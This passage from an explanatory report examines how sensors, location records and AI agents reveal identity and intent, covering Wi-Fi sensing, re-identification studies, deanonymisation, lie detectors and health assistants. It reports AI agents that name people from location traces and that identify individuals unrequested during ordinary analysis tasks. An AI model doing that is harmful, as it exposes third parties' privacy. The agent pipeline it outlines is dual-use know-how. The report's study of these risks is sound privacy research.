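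The app then sends alerts, shows live motion and keeps a feed of recent activity, with separate settings for when people are home, asleep or away. Comcast does not guarantee that the feature works. *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (Schneier, 2026) draws attention to a clause on the company's support page that lets Comcast share the information without further notice in connection with a law enforcement investigation, a court order or subpoena, or "any dispute to which Comcast is a party". The clause lists investigations separately from court orders, so it appears to allow some disclosures without a court order, where the law permits. Boing Boing's *Comcast's WiFi Motion service discloses your movements to third parties* (2025) quoted the clause more than a year earlier.

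In a small household, the feature can reveal who was moving, even though it is not described as identifying anyone. If two people live in a home and one is travelling, a record of movement at 3 a.m. is a record about the other. The subscriber decides whether to create this record, and a partner, lodger or babysitter may not know that it exists.

### Who can consent for a passer-by?

Wi-Fi sensing now has an official standard, IEEE 802.11bf. According to Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues in *IEEE 802.11bf*, it is meant to support uses such as detecting whether a user is present. KIT (2025) reported that the BFId team had urgently called for privacy safeguards in the "forthcoming" standard. IEEE, the engineering association responsible for the standard, published it on 26 September 2025, before the CCS conference opened on 13 October.

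Todt, Morsbach and Strufe describe the planned Wi-Fi sensing standard, 802.11bf, as having no privacy protections. The published version (IEEE, 2025) opens with a notice that users should consider data privacy and data ownership under the applicable laws, but this is a general notice for IEEE standards, not a technical safeguard against sensing. Changing 802.11bf would not be enough, because the unencrypted reports come from beamforming, which routers used long before the standard existed.

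The notice leaves privacy to the people who use the standard, which excludes passers-by. The café owner can agree to a router's terms but has no authority to agree to the identification of everyone on the pavement, and may not know that a third party is listening. A sign in the window would inform some people, but those who have to use the street could not refuse. *MultiGait* questions on similar grounds whether signs make participation in public recordings voluntary and informed. All 199 of its participants had volunteered to be recorded, but when asked individually, 16 declined to let other researchers have their recordings.

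To leave out people who opt out, a Wi-Fi recognition system would first have to recognise them, so it would need to store the profiles they objected to. Individual consent therefore cannot settle whether to identify people in public by Wi-Fi. Legislators can decide this for everyone within range, for example by applying the rules for video cameras and biometric data, as Todt, Dissert and colleagues recommend. Such rules would be harder to enforce for Wi-Fi than for cameras, because a device that only listens to Wi-Fi sends out nothing that an inspector could detect.

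## AI agents that put names to location records

A phone's location history soon becomes unique to its owner. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) reports that four points singled out 95% of 1.5 million mobile phone users in fifteen months of records. Each point gave only the hour and the area around a phone mast. Making the data coarser does little to protect people, because uniqueness falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times coarser would still single out about 95% × 10^(−1/10) ≈ 75% of people.

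The share of people whom four points single out varies between populations. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, China, and that additional points raised this only to nearly 80%. The risk also remains high in datasets covering a whole country, even when records are accurate only to about a square kilometre and an hour, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

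A location record can be unique without having a name attached. A colleague who knows four places and times from someone's week could pick out that person's record. A stranger who has only the record needs a source that connects places with names, most obviously a directory of home addresses. A name next to an address on a public website is enough, whereas recognising people by their gait or heartbeat requires an earlier recording of them.

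### Nine drivers out of 172

In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried to identify 172 drivers from GPS records. The drivers were Microsoft employees and their family members, who kept a GPS receiver in the car for at least two weeks. One of Krumm's four methods took the last stop before 3 a.m. each day and used the median position as the driver's home. Half of its guesses were within 61 metres of the actual home. Krumm then looked up the entry nearest each estimated home in a free online phone book. The best methods correctly named nine drivers, or 5.2%.

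The main obstacle was the directory, which returned the right name for only 33% of the drivers even when Krumm entered their true addresses. It did not contain 43% of the addresses, it gave a different name for 11%, and the remaining 13% were in buildings with several homes. The software that turned coordinates into street addresses was also poor, assigning only 1.2% of the recorded positions to the driver's home address, though people spend far more of their time there. Krumm expected both tools to improve because they had legitimate uses.

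Even this crude attack was hard to block completely. Krumm had to delete every point within two kilometres of a driver's home, or round all positions to a five-kilometre grid, before the methods stopped finding any home addresses.

### Forty-three people in Switzerland

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) replaced the single phone book lookup with AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and work towards a goal over many steps. The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to have their home and work addresses used in the experiment. They did not choose participants for being easy to find online.

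To avoid exposing anyone's real movements, the researchers simulated three weeks of GPS positions around each person's true home and workplace. They added measurement errors, gaps and invented leisure stops, and modelled the simulated data on a real dataset from a data broker, a company that trades in location records. The agents could use search engines, directories, public registers and social media, but not fake profiles or other deception.

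The system first looks for where the phone is at night and during the working day. It converts these places into addresses and checks a federal register for the number of homes in the residential building. Then it searches for people connected with both addresses and looks for independent evidence about the best candidate. If the evidence is too weak at any step, it stops without giving a name.

Thees and colleagues also searched the web themselves to see how precisely public information could identify each participant. The table compares their findings with the agents'.

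| What public information allowed | Agents gave a name | Agents found a household | Agents found neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Finding the household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agents gave 19 names, and 18 were correct. Those 18 were 72% of the 25 people who could be named and 42% of all participants. For two of the other seven nameable people, the agents found the right household, which reveals at least the surname. For another two, they found the right name but withheld it because they judged the evidence insufficient. An attacker who didn't mind more mistakes could accept weaker evidence.

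Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but the two figures have different denominators. Krumm identified nine of his 172 drivers, and the Swiss figure calculated the same way is 42%. If we count only the roughly 57 drivers who were listed in the phone book under their own address, Krumm's rate is 16%, compared with 72% for the Swiss data. The improvement is large either way, although the comparison is rough because the data differ.

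Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. With four running at a time, all 43 finished within a day. The total was about $96, or $5.35 per correct name.

Once a location record is linked to a name, every other point in it becomes information about that person's life. Thees and colleagues give the example of a local politician's weekly visits to an ice rink and Friday trips to a children's football club. If the record came from a fitness app, the name would also be linked to the pulse data stored with it and to any health scores a model had derived from that data.

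### Why houses and registers matter

GPS coordinates do not show which floor someone lives on. Of the 43 participants, 21 lived in single-household buildings, where the address leads to one family. The other 22 lived in shared buildings, where the same coordinates can fit dozens of households. The researchers designed the system to account for this difference. It can name someone who lives in a single-family house, but it can normally identify only the household in a small building with several homes, and it may stop searching at a large block of flats. The researchers do not report success rates by type of building, so it is unknown how much easier it is to identify people in single-household buildings.

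An address helps the agents identify someone only if a source lists who lives there. Nineteen participants appeared in a public residential register, and 17 had their name and home address on other websites. The study found that people in the register were easier to identify than those with little online presence.

Knowing the workplace helps identify which person at an address carries the phone. Thirty-three participants appeared by name on a company website, and 32 had a LinkedIn profile. If three adults live in a house and 200 people work at the office where the phone is during the day, usually only one person both lives in the house and works at the office. Keeping an address out of the phone book offers less protection when other websites publish it and an employer publishes a staff list.

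### What the small study can support

With so few participants, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 86% for the 18 of 25 nameable people, and about 75% to 99% for the 18 correct names out of 19. The researchers ran each case only once, so they do not know how often a second run would give a different answer.

The simulation probably made people's homes easier to find, since the software placed night-time positions around the true address and real GPS data may be noisier. But real records also contain real leisure trips, which an attacker could compare with club membership lists or event pages. The search for names was more realistic, because the agents searched for real people on the real web.

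All participants lived in Switzerland, whose building register lists the number of homes at each address. Many other countries have similar registers, but the agents would have to rely on rougher clues in countries without one. Directory websites also try to block automated searches, which may be a much bigger obstacle when searching for a million people than for 43.

Thees and colleagues did not measure how long a human investigator would take. An analyst earning $30 an hour would have to finish each case in about four and a half minutes to match the agents' cost, which seems unlikely for a search of this kind. The study does not show whether the analyst would name more people than the agents did.

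### Unmasking anonymous accounts

Agents can use the same approach on what people write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the person. It correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. This cost $1 to $4 per profile.

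The researchers warn that most anonymous users would be harder to find than people who link to their LinkedIn profile, who are not trying to hide. They also had the agent try to identify 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent proposed names for eleven, and the researchers judged nine of these to be correct but had no certain way to check.

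Adding more candidates protected people less than might be expected. In a separate test, a system built from several language models had to find the Hacker News account belonging to a LinkedIn profile. With its confidence threshold set so that 90% of its answers were right, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

As in the open-set search for people by their gait, some targets may have no match at all. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

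precision = *π*·TPR / [*π*·TPR + *π*·FMR + (1 − *π*)·FPIR]

where *π* is the share of targets who have a match, TPR the share of those people whom the system names correctly, and FMR the share whom it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of people without a match to whom it assigns a name anyway.

The formula can show how the Swiss result might change in a country with fewer public records. In the Swiss study, *π* was 25/43, TPR was 18/25, FMR was 0 and FPIR was 1/18, which gives the observed precision of 95%. If only one person in ten could be named and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to

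0.1 × 0.72 / (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.056) ≈ 59%

and about four in ten names would belong to the wrong person. This is only a rough guide, because it depends on a single false name among 18 people. But it suggests that innocent people could bear much of the harm where public records are sparse.

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on Reddit accounts. They estimated that, with a strict enough threshold, 90% of the matches it reported could be correct even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. At that threshold, it would find about 9% of the users who had one.

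### Identification without a request

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released. They gave an AI agent a few of a person's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and asked it to find that person's record among 1,000. With only two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one using Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time. The specialised algorithm from the original attack succeeded 56% to 60% of the time.

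They also gave agents 40 search histories from a set the internet company AOL released in 2006. The researchers chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and removed any in which users had searched for their own names. The agents produced ten names that the researchers could confirm from public sources. Because the histories were selected this way, the result does not show that a quarter of all search histories are identifiable.

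Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks, such as testing whether customers who write reviews spend more. Each task came with two tables, and exactly one person appeared in both. Claude 4.5 singled out that person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match, the rates rose to 92% and 85%. Each table had only ten rows, so real data would be harder to match. Still, a company analyst who asks an agent an innocent question about "anonymous" customers might be told who one of them is.

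Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced unrequested matches to 7% for Claude 4.5 and none for GPT-5. It also made the agents somewhat less useful. Claude 4.5's task-completion score fell from 0.97 to 0.92 on ordinary tasks and from 0.99 to 0.45 on tasks that named a target.

Such an instruction can prevent accidents, but an attacker would leave it out. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block deliberate attempts, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Thees and colleagues add that an attacker could run a freely available model on their own computer, which would leave no records with an AI company.

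### When a location record counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Under its preamble, people are identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to use the available means to identify them. Judging that likelihood requires considering the cost, the time required and the state of technology. Unchanged data can therefore come under the law if identifying people becomes cheaper.

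The EU's highest court clarified this test in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the agency should have told the people who commented.

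The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them (*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). If the codes really prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may fall outside the law for that recipient. In this case, an EU agency had collected comments and passed them to Deloitte in coded form. Because the agency could identify the people who wrote the comments, it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case was decided under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

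Under the full judgment, which Lexploria reproduces, identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. It would be hard to call $2.24 and 17 minutes of unattended computing disproportionate. According to the judgment, impersonal data can also become personal when their holder gives them to someone who has the means to identify people. They are then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder.

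The Swiss agents failed to name more than half of the participants, but a broker cannot tell in advance which records belong to people who can be named. It would therefore be safer for the broker to treat the whole dataset as personal data. The broker could still sell it, but would need a legal basis such as consent and would have to tell people who receives their data.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut compliance costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if a later recipient could identify them. This would weaken the court's rule on passing data on. Cheap agents would make the exemption harder to claim, because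 almost any company can now afford the means to identify people. A company could still argue that it was not reasonably likely to use those means.

The member states did not accept the new definition. On 21 October 2026, they agreed on a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for replacing names with codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and the Parliament have to agree on a text before the law changes. On 17 November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments as planned in its collection *Digitaler Omnibus*.

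## What a person is typing, choosing or planning

A location record shows where a person has been. Other inferences concern what people are about to do or are trying to hide. Engineers and security agencies both call this "intent", although recognising a finger pinch from muscle signals has little in common with identifying an airline passenger who means harm.

### Commands to the muscles

Muscles produce small voltages when they contract, slightly before the limb moves. Surface electromyography measures these voltages with electrodes on the skin. Many of the muscles that move the fingers are in the forearm, so a wristband can record much of what the hand is doing. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes such a band from Meta. It takes 2,000 readings a second on 16 channels. Neural networks translate the readings into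 cursor movements, gestures such as pinches and thumb swipes, or handwriting.

A model trained on one wearer works much worse on the next, because anatomy differs and the band never sits in quite the same place. Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate model for each of 100 people, and for 98% of them no one else's model worked as well as their own. The solution was to train on thousands of people at once. For the largest handwriting model, the percentage of characters it misread roughly followed

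error = 2.1 + 26.1 *N*^(−0.36)

where *N* is the number of people in the training data, in hundreds. The formula gives an error of 45% with 25 people and 8% with 6,527. On people the models had never seen, both handwriting and gesture recognition were more than 90% accurate.

The researchers also had newcomers use the band live, in groups of 17 to 24 for the different tasks. Everyone completed every trial. After practice, they wrote at a median of 20.9 words per minute, compared with 25.1 for people writing with a finger on a surface and 36 for typing on a phone. The groups were small, but the band worked for new users, while the depression detectors did not. One reason is that the models learned from precisely labelled data. A screen told thousands of participants which gesture to make, and software then worked out when they had made it to within a fraction of a second.

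The band picks up commands that have already reached the muscles. Meta (2025) stresses that the band does not sense signals from the brain, so it can't read anything from someone who is still deciding whether to send a message. The participants were also trying to be understood. They copied words from a screen with their fingers held as if around a pen, and some received coaching such as "write more continuously". A band would probably read less from someone jotting down notes without thinking about the decoder.

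### Digits from a phone's movements

When someone writes on a touchscreen with a finger, the phone shifts and tilts slightly, and its motion sensors record the movement. *Handwritten Digit Leakage from Smartphone Motion Sensors* (Álvarez Casado, Rantahalvari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those recordings reveal what the person wrote. It used 19,628 single digits that 481 people drew on their own phones without supervision.

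For 75 people who were not in the training data, the model identified the right digit 57.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The right digit was among its top three guesses 82.6% of the time. Accuracy was 58.8% in a test where both the 59 people and their nine phone models were new. Training the model on other drawings by the people in the test raised accuracy only from 54.8% to 56.7%, so the model had evidently learned how drawing a digit moves a phone, and not just how particular people write. Keeping the phone fairly still offered little protection, since accuracy was 57.5% on the recordings with the least motion.

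If errors on separate digits were independent, the model would get a whole four-digit code right in 0.577⁴ ≈ 11% of cases. In 47% of cases, the code would be among the 3⁴ = 81 combinations of its top three guesses for each digit, out of 10,000 possible codes. But the researchers did not test codes, and people usually tap them instead of drawing them. Studies from 2011 and 2012 did recover taps and keystrokes from motion sensors, but their conditions were too different to compare accuracies.

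A flaw in the data makes even the single-digit result uncertain. Everyone drew the digits in order from 0 to 9, and a classifier given only a drawing's place in the session identified the digit correctly 99.7% of the time. The main model was not given this information, but people may shift their grip as a session goes on, which would provide indirect evidence of a drawing's place. The touchscreen also recorded when each drawing began and ended, which an eavesdropper with only the motion data would have to work out. Álvarez Casado and colleagues therefore do not claim to have demonstrated a working attack.

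Headsets record input more directly. A wearer may choose letters on a virtual keyboard by looking at them, pointing at them or turning the head, so the movement data can indicate which keys the wearer chose. Anyone who receives detailed gaze or pointing data could in principle reconstruct the text, including a password shown only as dots. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that headsets need eye, head and hand tracking to work at all, so wearers can't simply switch off the sensors.

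### Where someone will go next

A well-known analysis of call records from 45,000 phones concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict where a person will be in the next hour with up to 93% accuracy. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) showed that we can learn little from this figure about where people go. They used GPS data from 604 participants, mostly students, in a Danish study. With one-hour steps and squares 1.7 km wide, about the same scale as the earlier analysis, predicting that nobody would move was right 88% of the time. People spend most hours at home or at work, so a model can score well without predicting any trips.

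When the researchers excluded the time people spent in one place and looked only at where they went next, the upper limit fell to 71%. A simple model that picks the place the person has most often gone to from their current location was right 40% of the time.

The limit comes from the entropy *H*, which measures in bits how uncertain the next place is, given the person's earlier movements. The researchers solve

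*H* = −*Π* log₂ *Π* − (1 − *Π*) log₂(1 − *Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1)

for *Π*, the highest possible accuracy, where *N* is the number of different places the person visits. They describe this limit as attainable by some still unknown algorithm, but that need not be true. Suppose someone visits 50 places in all and always picks the next one at random from four that depend on where they are. The entropy is 2 bits and the formula gives a limit of 78%, yet no algorithm could be right more than 25% of the time. So 71% may be well above what any model can achieve. The same caution applies to a limit of 85% for the population of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, which *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites from an earlier study.

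People's movements are harder to predict on unusual days. In *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility*, Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2024) used GPS data from people in Boston, New York and Seattle who had agreed to share it. Each model predicted five possible next locations, each a rectangle of about 1.2 by 0.6 km. A model that used only a person's own history included the right location about 97% of the time on days that closely matched earlier ones, but 0% of the time on days with little or no resemblance to them.

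That 0% is nearly built into the test, since a model that counts someone's past trips cannot predict one they have never made. The researchers' remedy was to add other people's movements:

*M* = (1 − *S*) *I* + *S C*

Here *I* is the person's probability of going from the current place to each destination, and *C* is the probability for everyone who sets out from there. *S* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how varied the person's past choices from that place are. For someone who always goes straight home from the office, *S* is 0 and the model uses only personal history. Over all trips, the mixture improved on personal history alone by 12% to 15%, and a more complex neural network did only slightly better. On the most unusual days, crowd data alone worked best, and its five guesses included the next location 40% to 47% of the time.

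This is a real gain, but the crowd model gives everyone who leaves the same place the same prediction. It did best near city centres and Boston's airport, where many people head for the same few destinations. It is useful for planning bus routes but can't be used to infer a particular traveller's plans. Personal history goes out of date. In New York, the accuracy of predictions based on it fell from 48% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to 29% by the following summer, while the crowd model's accuracy fell only from 54% to 52%. Personal history also often can't predict the trips people would most want to keep private, such as a first visit to a divorce lawyer or a cancer clinic.

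### Watching passengers for bad intentions

Security agencies want to detect intentions that people conceal. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to do this with human observers, under a programme called SPOT. Officers watched passengers in the queue for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave points for each sign. They searched and questioned passengers whose score passed one threshold, and called the police if it passed a higher one. Automated systems rely on the same assumption, that a hidden intention shows in the body.

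*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the programme's results. By 2012, about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. At 49 airports over two years, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included false documents, outstanding warrants, drugs and undeclared cash, but there was no category for planning an attack.

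The Department of Homeland Security defended the programme with a 2011 study, in which SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. GAO found the comparison unfair. Officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less thoroughly. Passengers selected for their behaviour also started the questioning with more points, so they needed fewer new points before an officer called the police. At one airport, officers had made up the supposedly random numbers themselves. The department disputed the criticism, but these flaws would all tend to favour SPOT or make the comparison less reliable.

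Earlier research gave little reason to expect success. Across more than 400 studies, people who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right about 54% of the time, and training in fields such as policing made no difference. A small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad found that passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to need follow-up than randomly selected ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar appearance, which suggests that the officers were profiling people by their looks.

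TSA later shortened its list of signs and collected sources to support it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 signs. Of TSA's 178 sources, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces and similar material, and only three contained usable evidence. A later GAO review found that TSA had no data on the programme's effectiveness. After a decade of use, TSA could not show that the signs worked, though this does not prove that they are useless.

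### An automated lie detector

A camera and a neural network might detect signs that a human observer misses. The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and tested this idea, among others, at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard at home while a webcam recorded their faces. The software tracked 38 features, such as blinking, head movements and reddening of the face, and estimated whether each answer was truthful. A human guard saw the result and made the decision.

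The developers trained and tested the detector on 32 people acting as travellers, 17 of whom played liars with false identities and props such as soap powder as a pretend drug. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reports that accuracy on people not in the training data averaged 75.6% for truthful participants and 73.7% for liars. These averages came from only nine pairs of people, and the results for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the liars runs from 47% upwards, so the detector may have done no better than guessing. When the same people appeared in both training and test data, accuracy rose to 95%, probably because the model recognised them, as in the walking-speed example from Saeb and colleagues.

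In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) distinguish two objections to the system. The first is that it rests on the psychologist Paul Ekman's disputed theory that fleeting facial expressions reveal deception. They concede that this would matter little if the system were accurate enough, since a tool can work before anyone understands why. The second is that the system is not accurate enough. In one study, trained parole officers detected lies with 76.7% accuracy, slightly better than the software. The consortium never published the results of the border trials.

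A journalist took the iBorderCtrl test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), she answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four of her answers false. She learned this only by requesting her data under European privacy law. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but at the published accuracy such mistakes would be routine. In a 2020 answer to a *Parliamentary question*, the European Commission described iBorderCtrl as a completed research project that included deception detection among several components.

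### One hostile traveller in ten million

Even if the published accuracy held at a real border, most of the travellers flagged would be telling the truth. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that if 5% of travellers lied, 13.7% of those flagged would be liars. Half of the flags would be correct only if about a quarter of all travellers were lying.

Hostile travellers are far rarer than liars. Suppose 100 million people cross a border and ten of them plan an attack. The table compares iBorderCtrl's published accuracy with that of an imaginary detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only one harmless traveller in 1,000. The last column assumes that each flag leads to 13 minutes of extra screening, TSA's average for a SPOT referral.

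| | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged per attacker | Extra screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBorderCtrl's published accuracy | 7 of 10 | 24.4 million | 3.3 million | 5.3 million hours |
| Imaginary detector | 10 of 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 hours |

The first system would be unworkable. The second would also be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged, but a dozen or so full-time officers could check all the flags in a year, and the delay might be acceptable if ten attacks were stopped. Screening can therefore work despite a low base rate if the detector is good enough and a flag leads only to a short check, but the low base rate rules out treating a flag as evidence against anyone. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless traveller in ten million. Showing that its error rate was this low, with 95%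 confidence, would require screening 30 million harmless people without a false alarm.

The calculation also generously assumes that attackers show the same signs as actors pretending to smuggle soap powder. Refugees who aren't lying may show these signs because they are nervous, and an attacker may answer every question truthfully.

### What would count as proof

The evidence gets weaker as inferences move from people's movements to their motives, largely because it becomes harder to record what a person actually intended. Meta could tell thousands of people which finger to move, and a phone's GPS soon shows whether a predicted trip took place. Nobody has a comparable set of recordings from people whose hidden purposes researchers later verified.

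A study of smuggling could start to fill that gap, because officers can search travellers to check whether the detector was right. Researchers would fix the model and its threshold in advance, then record ordinary travellers at border crossings that had supplied no training data. Officers would search a random sample without knowing anyone's score. If 1% of travellers were smuggling something, a sample of 50,000 would contain about 500 smugglers, enough to measure the detection rate to within about four percentage points. The detector would also have to beat a model that used only age, sex and nationality, to show that it was doing more than profiling. If it did so by a wide margin, at several borders and against people who knew how it worked, that would show that sensors can detect at least some concealed purposes.

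That would still not show that they could detect an attacker. A 2008 review for the US Defense Department, which GAO cites, warned against treating success in catching drug smugglers as success in catching terrorists. Testing the claim directly would require recordings of hundreds of attackers, made before they acted. If one traveller in ten million is an attacker, 100 million travellers crossing a border would include only ten.

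## Health assistants that read their user's sensors

Sensors reveal little about motives, but people record many of their plans in calendars and may explain the reasons for them in chats with a language model. An assistant that can read both, along with data from a smartwatch, could use each source to interpret the others. For example, a racing heart at two in the afternoon is ambiguous on its own, but less so if the calendar shows a job interview at that time.

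Combining clues can turn a weak inference into a fairly strong one. In the earlier example, a test with 70% sensitivity and 65% specificity was right about only 18% of the people it flagged, because just 10% of the population had the condition. A flag doubles the odds (0.70/0.35 = 2), from 1/9 to 2/9. Suppose the flagged person's calendar also contains a type of appointment that is five times as common among people with the condition. If the test and the calendar err independently of each other, the odds become

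1/9 × 2 × 5 = 10/9

and the probability rises to 53%. Google has tested an assistant that had watch data but no calendar, and a team led from Harvard has tested a system that had the calendar but no watch data.

### Google's test with physicians

Narayanswamy and colleagues connected SensorFM to a health assistant that runs on Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's language models. The assistant wrote three health summaries for each of 31 real people, 12 without a diagnosed chronic disease and 19 with a condition such as diabetes or depression. The first summary used only demographics and daily watch statistics. The second added SensorFM's predictions about things such as blood fats, depression and disturbed sleep. The third replaced the predictions with measured values.

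Four physicians rated each of the 93 summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, context, personalisation, potential harm and whether its claims were justified, giving 1,860 ratings. They did not know which kind of summary they were reading, or that a model had made predictions. Summaries with SensorFM's predictions scored significantly better than the basic ones on all five criteria. They did not differ significantly from the summaries with measured values (*p* = 0.396). The researchers conclude that the predictions are "comparable to the diagnostic ground truth" as background for an assistant.

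That conclusion is too strong, because the test compared predictions about many topics with measurements of metabolic markers, the only ones available. The predictions may have been as useful as measurements, or their breadth may have made up for their errors. A fairer test would compare the assistant's answers using predictions with its answers using measurements of the same traits.

The physicians also could not catch many of the wrong guesses, because they saw each person's metabolic panel but no answers to questionnaires on depression or sleep. If SensorFM wrongly inferred depression, they might have found a summary that gently raised the subject of mood thoughtful. SensorFM's AUC for depression was 0.73, so it would make such mistakes often.

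Nor did the physicians agree with each other. The researchers measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For the average of the four physicians' ratings, it was 0.65 for relevance, 0.42 for harm and −0.09 for whether the claims were justified. Averaging hides individual differences, so the reliability of a single physician is lower. The standard conversion is

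*r*₁ = *r*₄ / (4 − 3*r*₄)

which gives 0.32 for relevance and 0.15 for harm. The researchers attribute the result for justification to each physician's own standards of clinical reasoning. But then the average rating says little about whether predictions support a claim as well as measurements do.

A high *p*-value isn't evidence of equality. To show that two kinds of summary are equally good, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. The 620 ratings for each kind of summary came from only 31 people and four physicians, so they provide less evidence than 620 independent ratings would. The physicians judged finished summaries and could not ask follow-up questions, and nobody measured whether the advice would improve anyone's health.

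The comparison with the basic summaries is better supported. It suggests that predictions can make an assistant seem to know its user better even when they are often wrong.

### What a phone reveals to a language model

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE to find out what an advertising company could infer from a phone. They recruited 465 American adults, who gave the app access to their contacts, calendar, photos and current location. Two freely available language models drew inferences from the data, and a further step picked out those most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Each participant received five statements about themselves within about three minutes.

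Participants rated 48.8% of the statements accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About a quarter of the statements concerned location, 17% finances, and 11% physical or mental health. One statement correctly named a user's attention disorder and the drug they took for it.

The 48.8% figure is hard to interpret because some statements would fit many people. One described the user as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. To get a base rate, the researchers could have shown participants a few statements about someone else and counted how many they accepted. Instead, they cite an earlier finding that data brokers were right about people's gender and age group only 24.4% of the time. But the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, while PRIVA-SEE could choose what to claim.

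About a third of the errors that participants described were wrong inferences about income. The models tended to infer that people in a prosperous area were prosperous themselves, and the sample included an unusually large number of people on low incomes. In another 12% of the errors, the inference was true of somebody else. For example, PRIVA-SEE inferred from photos of a person with a horse that the user might own or ride one. The person in the photos was the user's daughter, though an advertiser could still profit from the mistake.

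Radway and colleagues expect companies to get better results, since their app used only ten photos per person and little computing power. However, the app chose those photos carefully, favouring screenshots and photos in folders with names like "private".

Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing each of four types of data with a social media company. Comfort fell for all four, most for photos and least for contacts, where it was already low. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they would not. These answers are stated intentions, and nobody checked the participants' phones later. The session lasted about half an hour, there was no comparison group, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

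A phone's permission box shows what data an app wants, but not what a model could learn from them. Apple requires developers to add a reason, which usually describes the benefits of sharing, but Android does not. Radway and colleagues recommend that both systems also warn users about likely inferences, for instance that location data can reveal where they live and work.

### Who may use an inference

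In the PRIVA-SEE study, participants were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences about them but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about the consequences of false information, for example if a burglar believed they were rich.

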